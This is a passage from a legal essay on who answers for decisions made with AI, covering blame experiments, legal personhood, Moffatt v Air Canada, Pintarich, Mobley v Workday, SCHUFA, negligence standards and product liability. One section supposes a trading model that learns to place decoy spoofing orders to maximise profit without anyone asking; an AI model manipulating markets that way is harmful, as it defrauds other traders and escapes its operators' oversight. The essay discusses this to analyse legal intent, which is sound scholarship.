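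Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held a human responsible when the AI acted independently. This doesn't follow. In both stories with a developer, the developer had plainly done something wrong, whereas the gap is supposed to arise when nobody has. We would need a version in which the developer tested thoroughly and the hack happened anyway. Besides, the philosophers' question is who deserves blame, not whom people in fact blame. In the third story, Henry merely told the AI about his political ambitions, yet he received an average of 49 points of blame. That looks more like the injustice Matthias feared than like evidence against him. (The ratings varied widely, so many participants blamed Henry much more or less than that.)

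The experiments are more useful as evidence of how easily a story's wording can shift responsibility. When the story described the AI as two components instead of one, the user's score for cause fell from 51 to 25, although he had done the same thing. A lawyer defending the user might therefore describe the AI as separate components. Adding a careless developer also appeared to help the user, lowering his score from 51 to 38. But those two scores come from separate experiments, and the later stories left out a passage about his political plans. He scored 42 in the first experiment, which also lacked the passage, so the developer's real effect may be quite small. The fall to 25 is too large for such differences between experiments to explain as easily.

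### Legal persons without minds

A company is a legal person. It can own property, make contracts and be sued, even though it has no mind apart from the people who run it. A model's lack of consciousness therefore can't be a conclusive objection to making it a legal person too.

Waltermann makes this argument in general terms in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (2021). She argues that legal responsibility is a social construct, so legislators can attach it to whatever they choose. She is replying to writers who say that AI systems can't be legally responsible because they lack free will, intentions or some other feature of real agents. She also argues that "real" agency doesn't exist, even in people, but her argument about legislators doesn't depend on that. The argument about legislators defeats premise 4 as a claim about what the law can do, but not as a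 claim about moral guilt. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* notes that no legal system currently treats AI systems as legal persons.

The law could make an AI system a legal person, but the comparison with companies gives less reason to think it should. A company can pay damages because it has assets. Its directors have legal duties, and its owners lose money if it behaves badly, so the threat of a lawsuit affects people who can change what the company does. If Parliament made our scoring model a legal person, the tenant could sue it, but she would get nothing unless somebody had given it money. If the authority had to provide the money, she might as well sue the authority. And if the model's liability replaced the authority's, the authority could avoid paying claimants by using a model with no assets.

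Waltermann answers this last objection by pointing out that the law could hold both the model and the company behind it responsible. That would stop the company from using the model to avoid responsibility, but it would also remove most of the reason for making the model a legal person. Perhaps the best remaining case for doing so is a system with so many contributors that a victim can't tell whom to sue. A single defendant with a compulsory fund would help the victim, though an insurance scheme could do the same without creating a new legal person.

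*AI and the law*, a July 2025 discussion paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, described legal personality for some AI systems as a potentially radical option. The Commission was concerned about harms for which no human or company would be liable. Personality might fill such gaps, but it might also shield developers from liability. The Commission did not recommend it, and suggested that existing systems may not be advanced enough to justify it. That last remark assumes that the case for personality grows with a system's abilities. The example of companies suggests otherwise. Legislators gave companies personality because it was useful for a business with many investors to have a single owner and defendant.

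In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal dealt with a company that tried to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel, as stated on another page of its website, and it refused to refund the difference.

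Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one page of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

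The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but its outcome would be hard to avoid however one classifies chatbots. If the chatbot was a tool, the airline had published a false statement. Even if it had been as capable as a human employee, the airline would still have been liable, because employers answer for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. To avoid liability, Air Canada needed the chatbot to be independent in a way that its human staff were not. The tribunal did not have to consider whether the chatbot had decided anything, because the chatbot had only given Moffatt information and the airline itself later refused the refund.

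## When a machine's output counts as a decision

Unlike the tribunal in Moffatt's case, some courts have had to rule on whether a machine's output was a decision. Many legal rights exist only once there is a decision, such as the right to appeal against it or to rely on what it granted. On one view, which we can call the mental-process test, there is a decision only if a person reached a conclusion in thought. On the other, the function test, whether there is a decision depends on the task performed, regardless of what performed it or how.

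### Mr Pintarich's tax letter

The Federal Court of Australia decided *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) on the mental-process test. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years' tax returns late, and by November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest.

Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, dealt with the request and discussed it with Pintarich by telephone. The two men understood their agreement differently. Celantano wrote in his note that Pintarich was to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February 2015, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

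Celantano typed some details into one of the hundreds of bulk-letter templates that the office used. The system produced and sent a letter that he never read. The letter stated that the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included an estimated amount of interest. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone, so the letter appeared to waive nearly all the interest. The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on the last permitted day.

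The tax office kept charging interest. In May 2015 it refused the request, except for interest that had built up during its own delay, and demanded another $344,604.90. It later said it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to waive part of the interest. Pintarich argued in court that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again.

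Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter, on its natural reading, meant the stated sum would settle the whole debt, but he still lost. They held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter met the second requirement, but the first was not met because Celantano had not yet made up his mind about the interest. He had also wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

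The software filled in a form letter without using machine learning, and a typist could have made the same mistake. But the test allowed the tax office to disown part of its own letter while still treating the rest, which gave Pintarich until the end of January to pay, as a valid decision.

The two judges in the majority took their elements from a 1999 case about a refugee tribunal. The tribunal member had clearly reached a conclusion, and the dispute was about whether it had become final before a late submission arrived. The earlier court therefore did not have to consider an outward act with no conclusion behind it. The two judges acknowledged this difference but saw no reason not to apply the general description to Pintarich.

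### Justice Kerr's dissent

The third judge, Kerr, would have allowed the appeal. He accepted that a decision usually involves both elements, but thought this might be becoming "an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He said the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision.

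By that standard, the letter was a decision. Celantano had the authority to deal with the request, had discussed it with Pintarich and the accountant, and had meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. He added that a court order is a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended. There are procedures for correcting such an order, but nobody says it never existed.

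Kerr thought it would undermine the principles of administrative law if officials could renounce a decision by claiming that they had meant something different from what they wrote. The recipient of a letter cannot know what the official was thinking, and the agency will nearly always hold the evidence about it. The mental-process test therefore puts the risk of a faulty letter on the recipient, who is least able to detect the fault.

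The majority answered that the situation was "unlikely to arise very often", and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that its letter did not reflect a real conclusion. Kerr was sceptical, given how much agencies now combine automated and human work. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, agrees with Kerr and mentions a list of 29 Australian provisions that expressly let computers make decisions on an official's behalf. In October 2018, the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal.

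The harsh result is partly due to how the two sides argued the case. The appeal judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to rely on contract, or on estoppel, a doctrine that can hold someone to a statement another person has relied on. When he tried to, they ruled that it was too late, because the tax office would have called other evidence if he had raised these points at the trial. The tax office did not argue that it had made a decision that was invalid because of a mistake, so the court had to choose between a binding decision and no decision.

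The majority also discussed a 2015 case in which two organisers had asked a council in Western Australia for permission to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The court in that case held that when the council granted one application, it also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had thought about the refusal. The disappointed organiser could therefore ask for a review. The majority in Pintarich's case considered this compatible with their own ruling, since they accepted that their two elements might not apply to every issue. An Australian agency would thus have some difficulty blocking an appeal on the ground that nobody had thought about the refusal.

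### Workday's screening software

An American court applied the function test in a hiring dispute. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that he was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

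The federal statutes Mobley relied on apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims to go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true, so she did not find that Workday had discriminated against anyone or that its software had rejected Mobley.

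Lin started from the rule that a company is an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is such a function. She found nothing in the statutes or earlier cases that distinguished between delegating it to an automated agent and "a live human one". Courts had looked at the function rather than how it was carried out. In one case, the court held an outside administrator liable for calculating pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments, without asking whether its staff or a machine did the calculations. If Workday were right, Lin wrote, that administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a system that made the same calculation.

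At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly and intentionally supplied a tool that screened out everyone who had attended a historically black college, while the employers using it did not know. The lawyer conceded that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the vendor was not covered either. She thought Congress had included agents in the statutes to prevent this.

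Her gap differs from the one Matthias described because the imagined vendor knows what the tool does and is obviously to blame, but the statutes would not cover the vendor. The gap is also narrower than it may sound, because American law allows some claims based on the effects of a hiring practice, whatever anyone intended, and the employers might still lose such a claim.

Lin accepted that many software vendors are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, neither the company that sold the spreadsheet nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in the choice. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, did more than apply an employer's criteria "in a rote way", because they recommended some applicants and rejected others.

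This qualification is harder to apply than it looks, because a mortality table is as mechanical as a spreadsheet, yet the administrator who used one was still liable. The examples are consistent if liability depends on who controlled the criterion. The employer chose the age limit in the spreadsheet, but it had handed the pensions over to the administrator. On this reading, a vendor becomes an agent when the employer gives up part of the choice to it. Complicated software is only evidence that this has happened, since nobody at the employer can have chosen criteria that a model learned.

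### What Workday disputes

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over bring their age claims together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) estimated that the proposed classes might include hundreds of millions of people, and criticised Mobley's lawyers for doing so little to prepare.

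In June 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law does not protect people who live elsewhere and apply for jobs outside the state. She also allowed a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as a proxy for disability to proceed, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday could not get an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring age discrimination claims based on effects alone, according to a July 2026 report listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2023).

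On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the nationwide classes and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that customers switch on and configure the disputed features. It also says there is no evidence that the features ever scored most of the 15,000. The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027.

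Workday is now using the function test in its defence. If recruiters did all the rejecting, employers never handed that function over, and a court would have to examine the question job by job. One of its supporting points is fairly weak. Workday notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications for most jobs fail, and people who got the job have little reason to join the lawsuit. Comparing rejection rates among all applicants would be much more informative.

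### Who may delegate

Lin could assume that an employer may hire somebody else to screen applicants. But when a statute gives a power to a particular public official, that official generally may not delegate it without permission.

The Carltona principle in English law allows civil servants to make decisions on behalf of their ministers. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisitioning of its factory because a civil servant, and not the responsible minister, had considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene pointed out that no minister could personally attend to so many functions, and held that the official's decision was in law the minister's own. The safeguard was that a minister who left an important matter to somebody too junior would have to answer for it in Parliament.

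Without legislation, a court probably would not extend this reasoning to software and treat a model as the minister's other self, even though a minister can answer to Parliament for choosing a bad program as well as a bad official. Lord Greene was describing civil servants, whom a minister can instruct and question, and who can pass a difficult case to someone more senior. Our tenant's authority could not easily rely on the principle anyway, because it is a local council and not a government department. English councils normally need a statutory power to delegate, and the main one, in the Local Government Act 1972, refers to committees, officers and other councils.

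Sometimes the law requires a particular person to make a decision, and even a capable human substitute is not enough. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the detention order. The Court did not need to find that he had judged badly, because it held that the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally.

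Legislators can settle the matter by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions for the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for operating it. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats the minister as having made them. Kerr cited another Australian example, a law on registering business names.

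A clause of this kind uses a legal fiction in place of the mental process that the test would otherwise require, and it makes clear whom a dissatisfied person can challenge. But it does not guarantee that the computer has done everything a good decision requires. For instance, the provision on waiving tax interest generally allows a waiver only if the Commissioner is "satisfied" of certain things, such as that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable. If a program granted the waiver, somebody would still have to explain what it means for a program to be satisfied. Section 35a of the German act largely avoids this problem by excluding discretionary decisions from full automation.

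The power to decide is even more personal for judges, and they have begun to run into problems like Celantano's. In 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued rulings with errors from AI tools. An intern had used ChatGPT in one case, and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Neals withdrew his ruling and Wingate replaced his.

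On Kerr's approach, these were decisions with mistakes in them, and the judges used the ordinary remedies. Under the mental-process test, it also matters whether each judge had reached his own conclusion before the draft went out. If he had, the assistant only helped to express it; otherwise, the tool may have done part of the judging. The losing side has almost no way to find out which happened.

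### When a credit score is the decision

In European Union law, the test is whether a person was involved in the decision, not what the decider was thinking. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it.

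The word "solely" seems to exclude cases where one company calculates a score by machine and an employee at another looks at the score and refuses the loan. The Court dealt with this arrangement in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender information about a woman, and the lender turned her down. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

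The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score therefore affected the woman significantly, whoever signed the refusal. The Court left the German judges to decide whether national law authorised such scoring.

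As in Lin's hypothetical case, the judges wanted to prevent two companies from escaping a duty by dividing one decision between them. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score under the special rules on automated decisions, and the bank, which dealt with the applicant, would usually not have known how SCHUFA had arrived at it.

Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what the recipient does with it. Oddly, this means the same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and mere information when SCHUFA sends it to another. The Court did not give a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It is also not clear how the agency is supposed to know how each customer uses the scores.

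### The three refusals under both tests

We can now apply the two tests to the three versions of our tenant's refusal.

| Who refuses | Mental-process test | Function test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Officer alone | A decision, if the officer has authority and reaches a conclusion | A decision by the officer |
| (b) Model alone | No decision, unless a statute treats the output as an official's | A decision, because the system performs the task of refusing claims |
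| (c) Officer with the score | A decision, if the officer reaches a conclusion | A decision, but the model may share in making it |

In version (b), the mental-process test could help or harm the tenant. If there has been no decision, her claim is still open and she can insist that somebody decide it. But the authority might argue that she has nothing to appeal against, and she would need a ruling like the one about the polo tournament to rebut that argument. If the system had granted her claim by mistake, the authority could use the same test to disown the award, as the tax office did, perhaps after she had signed a lease relying on it. Under the function test, the system's letter is a decision whether it helps or harms her, and the authority has to correct mistakes through the ordinary procedures.

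The mental-process test is easy to meet in version (c). Celantano failed it because he had not made up his mind about the interest, not because he had considered it badly. An officer who glances at a score of 0.81 and clicks "refuse" has reached a conclusion, even if with little thought. Under the test, therefore, an unread template letter is not a decision, but an almost equally thoughtless approval of a machine's result may be one.

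A court following *SCHUFA* would look at the practice in the whole office. If officers refuse nearly everyone whose score is above the threshold, the score may itself be the decision. But high agreement in the authority's records would not prove that officers rely on the model. As in the earlier example, an officer and a model that are each 95% accurate would agree on about 90.5% of claims by chance, even if the officer never saw the scores. To measure that reliance, the authority would have to compare officers' decisions on similar claims with and without the score on the screen. The test in British law is now whether a person was meaningfully involved, which depends on what that person was able to check.

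The function test might also apply to the company that sold the authority its model. But Lin's ruling rested on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and the tenant would need similar wording in the law she relied on. Otherwise only the authority would be responsible for the refusal, as Air Canada was for its chatbot.

### Whether the tests depend on kind or degree

A judge who was convinced that language models think could still apply the mental-process test exactly as the majority did. The test seems to suit the view that machines differ from us in kind, because it requires a conclusion reached in thought, which Solove and Matsumi would presumably say a model cannot supply. But it would also exclude a person who had no authority to decide. If a neighbour had studied Pintarich's tax affairs and concluded that he deserved a full waiver, Pintarich would still have owed the interest.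 A model lacks authority too, however it reaches its results.

The nature of machines would matter only if a statute gave a model the power to decide and somebody objected that a model could not reach a conclusion. Courts do not have to resolve that objection when a clause treats a computer's output as the minister's decision, because the clause applies whatever happened inside the computer.

The function test applies whether or not people and machines decide alike. Lin compared the tasks they perform, so her reasoning would hold even if a model and a recruiter had nothing in common except the applications they work through. However, she needed a line between taking part in a choice and merely carrying one out, and that difference is one of degree. An employer can fix an exact age limit, list some qualities and let the software weigh them, or let a model learn from its past hiring. At some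 point in this series, the employer has handed over the choice. "Draws strongly" is the same kind of line, and both are defensible on Holmes's terms because the cases at either end are clearly different.

Article 22 comes closest to assuming a difference in kind, since its special rules apply when no person is involved, however accurate the machine is. But someone who thinks that officers and models differ only in degree can still defend it. A model can repeat one mistake across 100,000 claims, and a scoring model with 300 fixed variables has no variable for the reason our tenant applied late. These are reasons to let her put her case to a person, and they don't depend on a theory of what happens in that person's mind.

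## Fault, intent and defect

Even if the tenant can show that there was a decision and who made it, she still needs a legal ground for recovering her losses. Depending on the rule, she may have to prove that somebody was careless, that somebody knew or intended something, or that a product was unsafe. These rules rest on quite different assumptions about the decider, and several require no assumptions about it.

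### What a check is worth

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The best-known attempt to turn "reasonable" into a formula comes from an American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

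B < P × L

Suppose it costs the authority £4 to have an officer read a refusal before it goes out, and without this check there is a 0.1% chance of a mistake that costs the claimant £10,000. The expected loss is 0.001 × £10,000, or £10, so the authority should pay for the check.

That assumes the check catches every mistake. If an officer catches only 30% of them, reading the file costs £4 and prevents an expected loss of £3, so the formula no longer requires her to read it. She would have to catch 40% of mistakes for the check to break even.

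The answer can also differ between refusals. If the authority sends 10,000 refusals a year, it should expect about ten of these losses. Perhaps eight of them come from the 1,000 refusals with scores just above the threshold. Checking one of these borderline refusals prevents an expected loss of £80, while checking one of the other 9,000 prevents only about £2.20. The authority would then be negligent to send the borderline refusals unread, but not the others.

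This calculation does not depend on how the model reaches its results, but it does depend on how many people the model affects. Because a model repeats its mistakes, one precaution can protect many people. A £5,000 audit may be too expensive if it removes a £10 risk to one seasonal worker, but not if it removes the same risk for 1,000 of them.

In England, the tenant's own claim would probably fail before a court got this far. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1989), the Court of Appeal held that an official who had wrongly refused unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care, because Parliament had provided a right of appeal. The formula matters more where a duty clearly exists, as it does between doctor and patient.

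### The reasonable computer

Hand's formula deals with precautions people choose. A court could also ask whether the machine itself behaved reasonably. Negligence law is better suited to that question than one might expect, because it has never depended much on the defendant's abilities. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver who was doing her best hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver.

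The legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposed in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that the law should judge some machines by the negligence standard it applies to people. At present, a person who causes an accident is normally liable only for negligence, whereas the maker of a defective machine can be liable without fault. Abbott thinks this discourages people from using machines that are safer than people. His proposal covers computers that do a job a person used to do, if the maker can show that the computer is safer than a reasonable person. The law would then ask only whether a person who acted as the computer did would have been negligent. Once machines are clearly safer, Abbott would judge people by the standard of a reasonable computer.

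That last step has a precedent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but he thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. A hospital that ignores a cheap and much more accurate diagnostic tool may one day be held liable for the same reason.

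Abbott's single standard is harder to apply when people and machines fail on different cases. A diagnostic program might make half as many mistakes as doctors but still make a few that no doctor would. Negligence law normally judges the particular act, so a driver who runs a red light can't defend herself by pointing to 20 years without an accident. By that test, the program would be negligent whenever it made a mistake no doctor would make, despite its better record. If courts looked at the overall record instead, the patients harmed by those mistakes would get nothing, although they would have had a good claim against a doctor who made them. Comparing average accuracy doesn't settle which approach courts should take.

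### Errors that a user cannot foresee

Abbott's proposal is mostly about machines that replace people. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, considers people who use AI to help them decide, such as doctors and financial advisers. He argues that AI places opaque, statistically derived code between a person's choice and its consequences. The user can't predict when the code will be wrong, so it is hard to say what she should have done differently.

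Suppose the model is right on 95% of claims, and the officer who sees its score on her screen would be right on 90% on her own. If she overrides the score whenever she disagrees with it, her accuracy falls to 90%. If she can't tell which of her disagreements are justified, the careful choice is to follow the model every time. If she and her colleagues did that for 100,000 claims a year, they would make 5,000 mistakes without any of them being careless.

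Selbst concludes that injured people will regularly lose out, because errors stop being the user's fault and become statistical certainties built into the technology. Courts gradually learn what careful use of most new technologies looks like, but he doubts they will with AI unless legislation at least requires developers to make it interpretable and transparent. He also identifies problems with the limits of human attention, new security weaknesses, and errors that fall more heavily on some groups.

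His argument is strong for individual users but weaker for the organisations that employ them. Negligence does not usually require the defendant to have been able to foresee the exact accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp fell into an unattended manhole and exploded. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable, and that was enough for liability. Likewise, an authority that knows its model's error rate can calculate whether a check is worth £4, even if it can't predict which refusals will be wrong.

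Claimants bear the losses from errors that remain after every worthwhile check, whether a person or a machine makes them. The difference when a machine takes over lies in what happens to an employee's careless slips.

### The UK statement on AI harms

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for an employee's careless mistake, even if it chose, trained and supervised her well. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how English law would deal with the same mistake by a machine. They wrote this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement covers harms that nobody caused deliberately. Courts don't have to follow it, but there are few judgments on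 the subject yet.

Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the statement treats vicarious liability as unavailable because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong that somebody else could be liable for. A company that replaces a careful workforce with a carefully chosen model might therefore reduce its liability without reducing the harm. A customer injured because a clerk carelessly misread a figure only has to prove the clerk's mistake, but if a model misread it, she has to find fault in how somebody built, tested or used the model.

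Some claims avoid this difficulty. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's false statement because the tribunal treated the statement as the airline's own. Another possible route is a non-delegable duty, which the final legal statement covers more fully than the draft did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Hospitals and schools, for example, must in some situations ensure that people in their care receive proper treatment, whoever provides it. But a hospital is normally in breach only if whoever provided the treatment was careless. To apply the duty to a model's mistake, a court would need some idea of what counts as carelessness by a model, which Abbott's reasonable computer would supply. Abbott was in the expert group that the statement's drafters consulted. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* notes that the statement also considers whether someone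 could be negligent for not using AI.

The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation* describes autonomy in the consultation draft as meaning that outputs are hard to predict from inputs, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control. All three are matters of degree, and each applies to some extent to a junior employee. The drafters did not conclude that autonomy requires a new body of law. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, developers and users are likely to be liable when AI acting autonomously causes harm, unless the harm was unforeseeable. That exception leaves room for Selbst's objection, but how much depends on whether courts require the particular error to have been foreseeable or only errors of that kind.

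Proving causation can be just as hard. A claimant must normally show that she would not have suffered the harm but for the defendant's fault, and when a data supplier, a developer and a user are all involved, each can blame the others. Burges Salmon report that the final statement adds that courts may instead ask whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage. It also mentions the exception from *Fairchild* (2002), in which the House of Lords allowed workers with an asbestos-related cancer to recover damages from employers who had increased their risk, although nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. English judges have kept that exception narrow, so it is unlikely to help in most AI cases.

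### Intent without an intender

Some legal rules require that the defendant intended a result or knew a fact, so carelessness is not enough. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), by the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee, argues that these rules may stop working when an opaque model makes the decision.

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places large orders that she means to cancel and profits when other traders' reactions move the price. American law defines the offence by the intent to cancel, because honest traders cancel orders all the time. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a trader who had used software to spoof. The prosecution's evidence included testimony from the programmer, whom Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". Although software placed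 the orders, Coscia's request made his intent easy to establish.

If a firm trains a model only to maximise profit, the model may learn to place decoy orders because they made money in the training data. It may do this without anyone asking for it, and people may be unable to tell from the weights what the orders are for. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale of liability based on how transparent the model is and how closely people supervise it. With a transparent, supervised model, courts could apply the usual tests of intent to the people involved. The more opaque and independent the model, the more they should ask whether it was reasonable to deploy it in that way. He prefers this to strict liability for everything a model does, which could discourage smaller developers.

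In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that AI programs have no intentions. They suggest that the law should either attribute intentions to the programs or apply objective standards, which measure conduct regardless of anyone's state of mind. The people and companies that design and use the programs would be responsible for meeting these standards. Ayres and Balkin's guiding principle is that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

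Ayres and Balkin give defamation as one example. An American politician who sues over a false accusation must show that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents the accusation, the developer may never have heard of it, and they assume the chatbot knew nothing. A rule designed to protect human speakers would then protect the company from almost all liability. Under an objective standard, a court could ask whether the company used reasonable safeguards and acted on complaints.

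This works better for compensation than for punishment. Criminal law often requires intent because imprisonment and the stigma of a conviction are too harsh for an honest mistake. People who deploy a model deserve the protection of that requirement as much as anyone. A regulator could still fine a trading firm for failing to detect its model's spoofing, if that failure were a separate and less serious offence.

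One can accept Ayres and Balkin's rule without sharing their view of machines. A language model that plans a task over several hours does something many people would call pursuing an aim, and philosophers disagree about whether an intention requires anything more. Even if the model has intentions, the company behind it should use reasonable safeguards. Whether models have intentions is crucial only if the law keeps a requirement of intent and looks for that intent in the model.

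### Ether at 250 times its market price

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. B2C2, a trading firm, used an algorithm on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The algorithm's designer, Maxime Boonen, gave it a fallback price of ten bitcoins for one ether, to use when the exchange had too few orders to show a realistic price. Ether was then worth about 0.04 bitcoin.

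In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some of its systems after changing passwords, and the exchange stopped receiving outside market prices. Few orders remained, and B2C2's algorithm used its fallback price of ten bitcoins per ether. Quoine's software wrongly classified two other customers as unable to cover their loans and bought ether for them at whatever price was available. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

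Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, relying on a rule that a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. But no person on either side had known about the trades when they took place. The trial judge had said the algorithms had "no mind of their own", since they did only what somebody had programmed them to do. Four of the five appeal judges therefore looked at what Boonen knew, from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. They asked whether he had realised that anyone who accepted his fallback price would be acting by mistake, and had meant to take advantage of this. They found that he had not, and Quoine lost.

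Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have realised at once that a serious error had occurred. Anyone who saw ether selling for 250 times its normal price would have realised this, so Lord Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades.

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Determinism is not quite the right dividing line for machine learning. Our scoring model is deterministic too, because its weights stay fixed, but nobody chose how it would treat a recent change of address, whereas Boonen did choose the number ten. The engineers chose an objective and the data, so a court following the majority could ask only whether they knew what sort of rule those choices were likely to produce. Lord Mance's test does not depend on what the engineers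 knew, because he asks what a reasonable person would have noticed about the result. It is in effect the kind of objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend.

### Defective software

In product liability, an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the rules that have applied to defective products in Europe since 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected by the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025). The old rules still apply to earlier products.

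The legislative text published by the Council of the EU (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of "product", except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Because this test concerns the product's safety, a court doesn't have to know whether a model understands anything.

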